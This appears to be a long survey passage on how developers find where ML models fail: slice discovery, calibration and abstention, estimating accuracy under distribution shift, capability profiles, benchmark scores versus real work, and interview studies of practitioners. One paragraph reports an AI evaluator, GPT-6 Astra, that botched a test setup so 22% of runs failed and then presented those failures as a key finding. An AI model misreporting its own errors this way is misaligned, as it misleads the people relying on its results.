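| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

On LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate to about 3.7%. A practitioner with a fixed list of yes/no properties may as well use the standard procedure and run the same check on new data.

Both methods find little in small samples. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, JANUS confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time. It reached a rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36 or 37 points for the first two sample sizes and 46 or 47 for the third. Finding no weak domains in the public benchmarks is therefore limited evidence that the model has none there.

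It helps to name suspected groups in advance where possible, because testing fewer groups means each test needs fewer cases. Suppose the error rate is 50% in a group and 40% outside it. A single test at the 5% level needs about 390 cases from inside the group and 390 from outside for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the group is one of 200 being tested and the developer uses the Bonferroni correction, the test needs about 1,000 of each.

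### What people conclude from a slice

Most searches of images end with a person looking at a set of pictures and deciding what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first study of whether those conclusions are correct. Their 15 participants, computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, each looked at 12 slices of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot, or a random draw of the model's errors, and the participants didn't know which.

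For each slice, participants described a group of pictures on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then looked for other pictures that matched each description, and found enough to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
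|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. A developer who used it and acted on every conclusion would still have been wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

People also had no good way to tell which conclusions to trust. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a slice fitted a participant's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, almost the same as the 61% for the two algorithms overall. This is probably because the algorithms select errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes and 20% of giraffes next to trees. If the validation set has 100 pictures of giraffes next to trees, the model misses 20 of them, and an algorithm that groups similar errors could return exactly those 20. Everybody would then describe the slice as giraffes next to trees and wrongly conclude that the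 model does worse on them than on other giraffes.

Participants often described the same slice differently. Three participants saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. For 30%, all three descriptions were different.

Several participants wanted to see more pictures to check their ideas. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people do this for object detectors. The tool groups missed objects and false detections by how the object and its surroundings look, and language models write an explanation of each group. Users can also describe their own group, and the tool finds matching cases and calculates how well the detector does on them. Two computer-vision specialists who work on automated driving helped define what the tool should do, and the researchers evaluated it with an expert study and three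 worked examples.

Evidence about users has grown more slowly than the number of methods. Yu and colleagues interpreted most of their slices themselves, and Konforti and colleagues judged the newly found weaknesses only by looking at examples. Automatic descriptions can also be wrong, so user studies are still needed. For one slice of misclassified women's faces, Domino's explanation of the errors was "man".

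### Weaknesses missing from the validation data

The most serious objection to all these searches is that they can't find a weakness on cases missing from the validation data. If a car maker's photographs include no snow, no grouping of the detector's errors will reveal that it misses stop signs in snow. A few snowy pictures might not be enough either, since SliceLine by default ignores any slice with fewer than 32 cases or less than 1% of the data.

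One way to find unnamed weak domains is to make new test cases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an agent that runs experiments on an image model. The agent proposes something the image model may rely on, such as a classroom background for recognising teachers. It then generates or edits pictures to test the idea and uses the results to choose the next experiment.

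When the agent reaches a conclusion, it has to predict that the image model's scores will differ between two sets of pictures. A separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of teachers in classrooms and teachers elsewhere, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If the scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again, up to ten times. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

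Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models in which they had planted a known reliance, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. The agent's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than earlier methods' conclusions did, and they improved over successive rounds. The agent had more trouble identifying reliance on two attributes. It identified both in four of five models that required the two together, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, but in only one of five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

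On widely used models, the agent found that CLIP recognises scientists partly by traditional laboratory settings and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. The second result would matter for a car, but a developer would still have to count how many real pedestrians the detector misses away from crossings, because a lower score there is not an error rate.

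Repeated attempts also bring back the multiple comparisons problem. A false idea with a 5% chance of passing each round would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds. A final test on new, real photographs would guard against this and against oddities in the generated ones.

Generated tests answer the objection only in part. Li and colleagues note that the agent depends on the quality of the generated pictures, which can be poor for rare or unfamiliar subjects, the same subjects most likely to be missing from a validation set. The language model's biases also limit which ideas the agent tries. The agent did worse at finding planted dependencies that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron. For conditions that the generator can't draw well, a developer still has to collect real cases, for instance by sending a test car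 to a place where it snows.

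## Predicting failure on cases and tasks not yet tested

Developers cannot test every condition that a product will meet after release, so practitioners have to predict failures in the untested conditions from indirect evidence. The easiest evidence to get is the probability that most classifiers attach to every output.

### Confidence and abstention

A chest X-ray model might return "pneumonia, 90%". That number is informative only if the model has good calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right:

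P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure calibration, testers usually sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contain more answers.

A model can use its confidence to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. Whoever configures the product sets the confidence threshold for answering, and a higher threshold means fewer errors but also fewer answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reads 1,000 scans. It is 99% confident on 500 of them, 90% on 300, 70% on 150 and 50% on the last 50.

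| Lowest confidence accepted | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |
| 70% | 950 | 80 | 8.4% |
| 90% | 800 | 35 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

A hospital that tolerates errors in 5% of the automatic answers would set the threshold at 90%. Its staff would then read 200 scans themselves, including 70 of the 105 the model would have got wrong.

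*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares this kind of curve with an ideal one. A model that ranked its answers perfectly would put all 895 right ones ahead of the 105 wrong ones, so it could answer 800 scans with no errors. Better calibration alone doesn't close the gap between the two curves, because a model that reported 89.5% confidence on every scan would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

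One of Rabanser's methods improves the ranking by comparing versions of the model saved at different points in training. If the prediction for a case kept changing between versions, the final answer deserves less trust. The method works on many kinds of tasks, but it needs the saved versions, and a hospital that bought a finished product doesn't have them.

### Confident errors in a weak domain

A model's confidence can be badly wrong on some cases even when it is well calibrated overall. The skin-cancer model that recognised only the clinic's camera was right on 800 of 1,000 pictures, so if it reported 80% confidence on every picture, it would be perfectly calibrated on that set. But it would also report 80% confidence on the 200 pictures where the camera pointed to the wrong diagnosis, and it would be wrong on all of them. This happens because the model computes its confidence from the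 same features as its answer, so a misleading feature corrupts both.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data cause a different problem. Many classifiers with two possible answers turn a score *s* into a confidence with the formula

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a model has learned the score *s* = 2*x* from examples where *x* lay between −2 and 2. Its confidence is 88% for an ordinary case with *x* = 1 and 99.995% for a case with *x* = 5, which is unlike anything it trained on. The formula calculates confidence from how far a case lies from the dividing line between the two answers, and an unfamiliar case can lie very far from that line.

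For this reason, some products run a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. One such check for chemicals is leverage. For pictures, a program can convert each new one into an embedding, measure its distance to the nearest training pictures, and flag the picture if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of ordinary pictures.

Most of the answers the check flags can still be correct. If 200 of 10,000 scans come from an unfamiliar machine, and the check flags 60% of those and 1% of the others, it flags 218 scans in all. If the model is wrong on 30% of scans from the unfamiliar machine and 5% of the rest, only about 41 of the flagged answers are wrong. The check would also miss all 200 of the skin-cancer model's errors, because those pictures came from the same clinics and cameras as the training data.

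A deployer with some labelled local cases can go further by training a small second model to predict when the first one is right. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) works through an example in which the original model's chance of being right depends on a single feature *x₂*:

P(right | x) = 1 − q·x₂

With *q* at 0.4, accuracy falls steadily from 100% where *x₂* is 0 to 60% where it is 1. The second model may need only a few cases to learn that slope. A replacement for the original classifier would have to relearn the whole task from the same few cases and could become overconfident. The audit also avoids replacing a working model if nothing has changed at the new site. The argument for a second model is weaker where accuracy depends on many features at once, since that model would then need far more data.

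### Who gets no answer

Abstention can make a product safer on average but worse for a particular group. For example, a model might perform poorly on a group of 100 patients, with high confidence in its answers for 40 of them, 20 of which are right, and low confidence in its answers for the other 60, 40 of which are right. Its accuracy for the group is 60%. If it abstains on the low-confidence cases, those 60 patients wait for a person, and accuracy on the remaining 40 falls to 50%.

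Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). On five image and text datasets, abstention could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, especially where the models relied on misleading correlations. More abstention lowered accuracy for some groups. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, abstention helped every group. The datasets were research benchmarks, so the results don't show how large the effect is in commercial products. Still, they give deployers a reason to calculate the share of cases answered and the error rate among those answers for each group.

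Rabanser adds that a developer could deliberately train a model to be falsely unsure about certain people, so that they never get an automatic decision, while its accuracy stays high. A lender, for example, could leave one neighbourhood's applications permanently "under review". Rabanser's defence includes a calibration audit, which treats a model as suspect if it reports 55% confidence on cases that it gets right 95% of the time. Auditors could miss the manipulation if their reference data contained few people from the targeted group.

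### Estimating accuracy at a new site

A hospital often has thousands of its own scans long before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how practitioners can estimate a model's accuracy from such unlabelled cases, using labelled ones from elsewhere. In the method known as importance weighting, each labelled case counts more if cases like it are common at the new site:

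estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·cᵢ, where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here *cᵢ* is 1 if the model got case *i* right and 0 if not, and the two *p*'s are how common such a case is at the new site and in the labelled data.

In the scanner example, the older machine produced 4% of the developer's test scans and 50% of the hospital's scans. Each test scan from the older machine therefore gets a weight of 50/4, or 12.5, and each of the others gets 50/96, or about 0.52. The model read 240 of the older machine's test scans and 9,260 of the others correctly, so the hospital can estimate the model's accuracy on its own scans, without confirming any diagnoses itself, as (240 × 12.5 + 9,260 × 0.52) / 10,000, or about 78%.

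Large weights make the estimate less precise. Each older scan now counts 24 times as much as a newer one, so by a standard formula the 10,000 scans give about as much precision as 1,536 equally weighted ones. With dozens of features instead of one, the weights can become so uneven that a handful of cases determine the result.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid this. It reweights the old data to match selected statistics of the new site, such as the average age and the share of scans from each machine, while keeping the data as close as possible to the original. Across several kinds of shift, its estimates of the error at the new site were 30% to 70% better than those of the leading alternatives. It can also identify the features responsible for a drop in accuracy, if only a few features have changed along with the outcome.

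Importance weighting assumes that the link between a case's features and the right answer, P(Y | X), is the same in the test data and in the new cases. This assumption fails if a virus mutates so that loss of smell becomes a weaker sign of infection. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with loss of smell before the mutation and another 100 after it, and a model classes them all as infected. In the first group 80 are infected, but in the second only 40 are. The patients' features are the same in both groups, so every weight is 1 and the estimated accuracy stays at 80%, while the true accuracy falls to 40%.

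The method also has nothing to reweight if the hospital's machine never appeared in the labelled data. A fault in the data can look like a change in the patients. If the first hospital records temperatures in Fahrenheit and the second in Celsius, the program may treat all the second hospital's patients as if their temperatures were dangerously low.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, but they assume that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy at the new site. Every method that uses only unlabelled cases needs some assumption that limits how the new site may differ, because otherwise those cases are compatible with almost any accuracy. A few confirmed diagnoses can test the assumption. If the clinic confirmed the diagnoses of 50 of its patients with loss of smell and found the model right on 20, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on such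 patients would run from 28% to 54%, which rules out 80%.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

A hospital knows what its scan reader is for, but people use a general-purpose language model to draft contracts, plan lessons and fix spreadsheets. No developer can list all these uses in advance or collect test cases for each. One response is to describe tasks by the abilities they require, so that results on tested tasks can help predict performance on new ones.

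*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved behind her back might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's.

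They then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. To measure success at a given level of one demand, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that a hard history question wouldn't count against a model's arithmetic. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 still fails about half of these questions at level 4.

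The 18 abilities form a capability profile. If a model's logical reasoning ability is 2 and a new task requires 4, the model will probably fail, however much it knows about the subject. The profile also shows the likely reason for the failure, which an average benchmark score can't.

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model. Each program takes a question's 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, and returns the probability that the model will succeed. They tested the programs on questions from tasks used in training, from tasks left out of it, and from benchmarks left out entirely.

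| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting success from a model's average accuracy would score 0.5 on the first measure, because it gives every question the same chance of success. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. It also took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the predictor that used the ratings took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

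On new benchmarks, the program still ranks a failure above a success about one time in four. Its rankings are accurate enough for choosing which answers to check first, but not for leaving the rest unchecked. The low calibration error may be more useful to a deployer, because it suggests that the program can estimate what share of a new batch of tasks a model will complete, even if it is often wrong about which ones will fail.

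These results are for models from early 2025 or before, and there are reasons to expect worse predictions for current ones. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and by at most 0.06 for the others. The question set also had few items too hard for the best models, which often succeeded even at level 5, so it can't clearly show where their limits are. Only about 300 questions tested the understanding of other minds, and few required a model to act over many steps.

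*ADELE technical blog* defends defining the abilities in advance instead of extracting them statistically from test results. Extracted abilities depend on which models and tests are in the sample, and they are hard to interpret. However, the profile can't include a demand that is missing from the list, much as G-AUDIT can't score an attribute that nobody recorded.

### What the 2026 follow-ups add

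Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method has since appeared in *Nature*. Other researchers have adopted the method's scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to pick small sets of test questions that can replace much larger ones, which would help deployers who can't afford a full test.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to give the levels a firmer meaning by tying them to how many people can answer a question. The original scales followed a rule of thumb:

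L = log_B(√B / p)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed. If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1.5, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.5. The follow-up starts from human test results. Because people who sit such tests are seldom typical of humanity, it uses a language model to adjust the success rates for schooling, age, health and other differences. The levels therefore rest partly on a language model's guesses about people.

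Another follow-up, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), adds propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A model with enough chemistry knowledge to answer a pharmacist's question may still fail because it is too cautious to give a dose. A profile of its abilities alone would predict success.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies profiles to jobs and warns about "hidden" demands, which raters may overlook because no human worker would find them difficult. An employer who hires a person with good exam results can assume many ordinary skills that the exam never tested. Those skills tend to go together in people but need not in a language model. For example, a model could score well on tests of understanding other minds by matching patterns from similar tests in its training data, and then misjudge a colleague in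 an unfamiliar situation.

### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Most organisations that choose a language model have no profile and look at benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

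*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% in October. Their scores on the index were also close, at 164 and 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Models with near-equal index scores therefore had equal results at work in October but very different results the next month.

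Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that marks only final answers would seldom catch that kind of mistake.

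Epoch is one small employer with its own house style, so another organisation might find a smaller gap or the opposite order. A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work, because a person still has to find and fix the faults. Models can meet Epoch's standard on some tasks, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

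Even within a benchmark, a single overall score can hide weak domains. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models on a separate set of 206 tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A software company that bought the top model on either list would have missed a better one for its work.

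Scores for single domains are imprecise because the 206 tasks are spread across 11 domains, or about 19 each. If a model passed about half of 19 tasks, the 95% interval for its true pass rate would run from about 30% to 70%. A benchmark's name also does not reliably describe what it measures. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam described as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities, while some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

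### The same questions in another language

A model that does well on a task in one language can do worse on the same task in another. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports results on a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, professionally translated into 14 languages. The model answered about 91% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa.

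The drop from 91% in Spanish to 81% in Yoruba roughly doubles the error rate. Lucky guesses also raise the lower score more. Each question has four options, so if a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the model had to guess on 12% of the questions in Spanish and 25% in Yoruba.

GPT-5 is no longer current, and its successors may have narrowed the gap, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes worse performance in languages that are less common in the training data. A translated exam probably understates the problem for many uses, because a model can pass it without writing a sentence of Yoruba or following someone who switches between Yoruba and English. Capability profiles don't yet solve this problem, because none of the 18 scales records a question's language.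 The Spanish and Yoruba versions of a question could therefore get nearly the same profile.

### Choosing a model by its score

A deployer can still use an index to draw up a shortlist, because nobody can test every model on the market and a model far down the index is unlikely to be the best choice for demanding work. When models score within a few points of each other, their order is very weak evidence of which will do a particular job better, and even the top-scoring model may not be good enough for it.

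The deployer can choose better by giving the shortlisted models the same sample of its own tasks, in the language its end users write, and grading the results by the standard it applies to staff. A small sample can distinguish two models only if their performance differs a lot. Suppose two models attempt the same 30 tasks. They both pass 12 and both fail 6, the first passes 10 that the second fails, and the second passes 2 that the first fails. The first model therefore passes 73% and the second 47%. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would still occur about 4% of the time.

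## How development teams and buyers learn a product's limits in practice

Practitioners use few of the methods described so far. When researchers ask development teams how they find out where a model performs poorly, most describe informal trials, a few accuracy figures, and problems discovered only after release. Most of this evidence comes from interview studies of five to 53 people, often recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it is better at showing how teams work than how common each habit is.

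### Problems that took years to appear

In one of the larger interview studies, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries in mid-2020. All worked on AI applications where errors could do serious harm, such as cancer detection, lending and landslide warnings. The researchers asked about "data cascades", flaws in data that cause further trouble later in a project. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% two or more.

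| Source of the trouble | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Physical conditions in use differed from those in the training data | 54.7% |
| Developers made decisions that needed a subject expert | 43.4% |
| Developers and the people collecting data had conflicting incentives | 32.1% |
| Organisations documented their data poorly | 20.8% |

Problems of the first kind took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. Teams had often collected their training data in clean conditions. Some models for detecting eye disease, for example, failed when specks of dust appeared on the images. A test set split off from clean training images contains no dust either, so the usual accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. A developer who had visited a clinic could have defined dusty images as a slice and tested them in an afternoon.

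In another case, an Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Rangers on patrol told the team that the predictions were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. The rangers could have pointed this out before training began. But practitioners mostly turned to experts like them to collect data, or to find out why a finished model didn't work.

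A team that had to throw away months of badly documented recordings counted as having a cascade, even if it never released anything. The 92% figure therefore doesn't mean that 92% of these practitioners released a product with a weak domain they didn't know about.

### A planted flaw that most practitioners missed

Interviews about past projects can't reveal problems that a team never noticed. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, avoided this limitation by giving 18 practitioners the same invented model, with flaws the researchers had planted. The model was supposed to tell blind people which room they were in, and an intern had trained it on pictures from a web search. Participants saw its accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused, and sample pictures, then described how they would decide whether it was ready for release.

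The training pictures were mostly bright, professional photographs of smart rooms, but blind users would send everyday snapshots of their homes. Only two of the 18 participants worried about this kind of distribution shift. Six worried about cases the model would get wrong with high confidence. Most began with the errors visible in the test results, and three-quarters of the more experienced participants discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted them.

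Slice discovery programs such as SliceLine already existed, but none of the participants mentioned using one. The main research tool they did mention was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. Only three participants tested their explanation of an error directly, for instance by covering part of a picture to see if the answer changed. The others would have changed the model or its data and checked whether the results improved.

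Participants also disagreed about when to stop. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users were blind, another would have compared the model with how often people disagree about rooms, and others would have let the client decide. None had a precise way to judge how serious each type of failure was. A team can't tell from a list of errors which domains are weak unless it has decided how much error is acceptable.

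An hour's conversation about an invented product is an imperfect guide to what people do at work, where they have more time and may know the users. Still, participants could have spotted the shift from the description without running any tests.

### Outside the largest companies

Smaller organisations have the same difficulties with less money. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups but also at other businesses and in local government. One start-up, whose model analysed videos of dogs, found that performance sometimes dropped unpredictably after retraining on new data. A richer company might have trained several versions and kept the best, but the start-up couldn't afford to. It therefore avoided adding new kinds of data until its users clearly needed them. This made the product more stable, but it continued to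 perform poorly on the kinds of data it already handled badly.

An interviewee at a medical diagnostics company believed the company was protected from blind spots, partly because its training and test images came from the same devices. But that makes the test likely to miss any problem with other devices. Five interviewees thought a biased model could still be safe because a person would override it or stop using it, which only works if the person notices the error.

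Later evidence suggests that practitioners cared more about overall correctness than about differences between groups. *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 practitioners about 11 qualities of an AI system and a survey of another 50 about good practice. Correctness ranked as the most important quality, followed by how well a model suits the data it will be used on. Fairness and the ability to apply what a model has learned to a new task got much less attention. Nine of the 15 interviewees worked at large organisations and only one at a small one, so the study adds little evidence about start-ups.

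### Trying out a language model

Teams that build on another company's language model often begin with what practitioners call a vibe check, which *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes as writing personal prompts and judging the responses by subjective criteria. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on products such as legal search tools and in-car voice assistants, and 12 of them started with vibe checks (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026).

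Lee and Kahng's *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports on interviews with five practitioners. In one team, three developers tried about 100 queries in total during sessions of an hour or two. If the results looked good, they settled on that version of the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every question.

A hundred queries can reveal a common fault but are likely to miss a rare one. Suppose 1% of real questions fall in a domain where the model is wrong 40% of the time. If the trial queries resemble real ones, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them comes from that domain, and a 33% chance (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰) that the developers see at least one error from it.

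Developers can improve these odds by choosing the queries deliberately. Some of Lee and Kahng's interviewees sorted test questions into easy, medium and hard. Others included irrelevant questions, abusive messages, or topics a client had banned, such as competitors' products. These categories are slices, though teams often kept them as informal lists in a shared document. Some teams in van der Maden and colleagues' study tested only the "happy path", where users behave as expected.

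Lee and Kahng also measured how much the choice of queries matters in a content moderation task. They had a language model write one set of typical user messages and another set aimed at unclear points in the moderation instructions. Of the typical messages, 3% exposed a failure, compared with 64% of the targeted ones. Simulated moderators with fixed rules decided what counted as a failure, so the gap could be smaller with real people. But the result suggests that asking ordinary questions is a poor way to find a product's weak domains.

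Some of the 19 practitioners used public leaderboards to choose a model, but none ran a full set of public benchmarks on a finished product, and one called benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement will remain necessary because qualities such as tone have no good automatic measure. Subjective judgement can be systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant, for example, tried the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud, and recorded a mark for each in a spreadsheet. Another developer could repeat that test after the next model update.

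Teams that build agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, also rely heavily on people to check outputs. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or on trial. Fifteen of the teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Among the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% had a language model grade them, and many did both.

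These teams also limit the harm an agent can do in domains they haven't tested. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some of the teams interviewed let an agent read a company's systems but not change them, or released it to their own staff first. These precautions are sensible when nobody knows where an agent will perform poorly, but they again depend on a person recognising a bad answer.

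### Subject experts

Experts seem to have a larger role in language-model products than in many of the projects from 2020. Fifteen of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study worked with experts, often throughout development. For example, lawyers checked legal answers, and other specialists looked for questions that a system couldn't answer reasonably.

Experts' time is still scarce. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Specialists in teaching helped write the criteria for a good answer, which the developers could hardly have done alone. But the specialists grew tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made the criteria hard to design. When the team couldn't get enough examples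 from them, it generated synthetic ones. It also combined the specialists' reviews with the developers' own judgement and scores from a language model.

Experts may review a product much less often than developers change it. One of Lee and Kahng's interviewees could arrange human review only about once a month. Developers can change the prompt many times between reviews, and each change may introduce a weakness that did not exist at the last review.

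### When teams stop looking

Teams often stop because they run out of time or ideas, without reaching a set standard. One of Lee and Kahng's interviewees spent two months adjusting prompts and saw accuracy improve, but eventually "had to settle".

Even when a test finds a problem, the team may not know what to do about it. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study described this difficulty. In one case, a young Black woman who tried a chatbot found it patronising. The developers accepted her criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or something else. In more complex products, the fault may also be in the search system that finds documents for the model.

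At another company, a practitioner asked what would happen if a product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well its answers are supported by the customer's documents, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw it. A third practitioner described colleagues who released products with known problems and promised to fix the problems later, which left the team with faults that nobody would ever fix.

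A team can sometimes act on a failure before finding its cause. If a chatbot gives bad answers about pensions, the team can send pension questions to a person or warn customers while engineers look for the fault. To do this, the team has to record which questions the chatbot answers badly, because a single average score doesn't include that information.

### Hospitals and their vendors

Hospitals buy many of their predictive tools, so they start with less information than the developers in these studies. In August 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into how health-care providers deal with racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) described the early findings in a letter opposing a federal proposal to drop the rule on clinical model cards.

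Many hospitals told the inquiry that they relied on vendors' assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built the models, because vendors treated important details as trade secrets. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether bias remained. That check matters because the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input. The letter reporting these findings was written to support keeping a rule and gives no counts, so it can't show how common the problems are.

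*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that, in a 2023 national survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to run such tests.

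These are hospitals' own reports, and a "test" could mean anything from a single overall score to a careful breakdown by age, ward and machine. Vendors' secrecy explains only part of the shortfall, because a hospital can still test the finished product on its own records, as the University of Michigan team did with Epic's first sepsis model.

### Errors that nobody reports

After release, teams can learn from complaints, from cases where staff override the product, and from monitoring. Each of these misses certain errors.

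Users can only report problems they notice. Seventeen of the practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study collected feedback from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but several doubted that these were much use. One who worked on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible mistakes the user found. Another, who worked on voice systems for cars, described tests in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had worked.

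Overrides reveal false alarms much better than missed cases. The software can record a nurse dismissing a sepsis alert for a patient without sepsis, but a missed case produces no alert to dismiss. Results from the three Boston hospitals that tested Epic's second model show how misleading an override log could be. The table assumes that staff would dismiss every false alert and no true ones.

| Age | Alerts | Alerts dismissed | Sepsis cases missed |
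|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | About 80 | 76% | 65% |
| Over 69 | About 2,700 | 86% | 33% |

The alert missed about twice as large a share of sepsis cases in younger patients as in older ones, but a manager who saw only the dismissals would think it worked better for younger patients.

Monitoring can catch missed cases if someone eventually records the right answer, but this may take a long time. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. Its developers learn about its errors only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. Sometimes nobody ever learns the right answer. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because of a model's prediction will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

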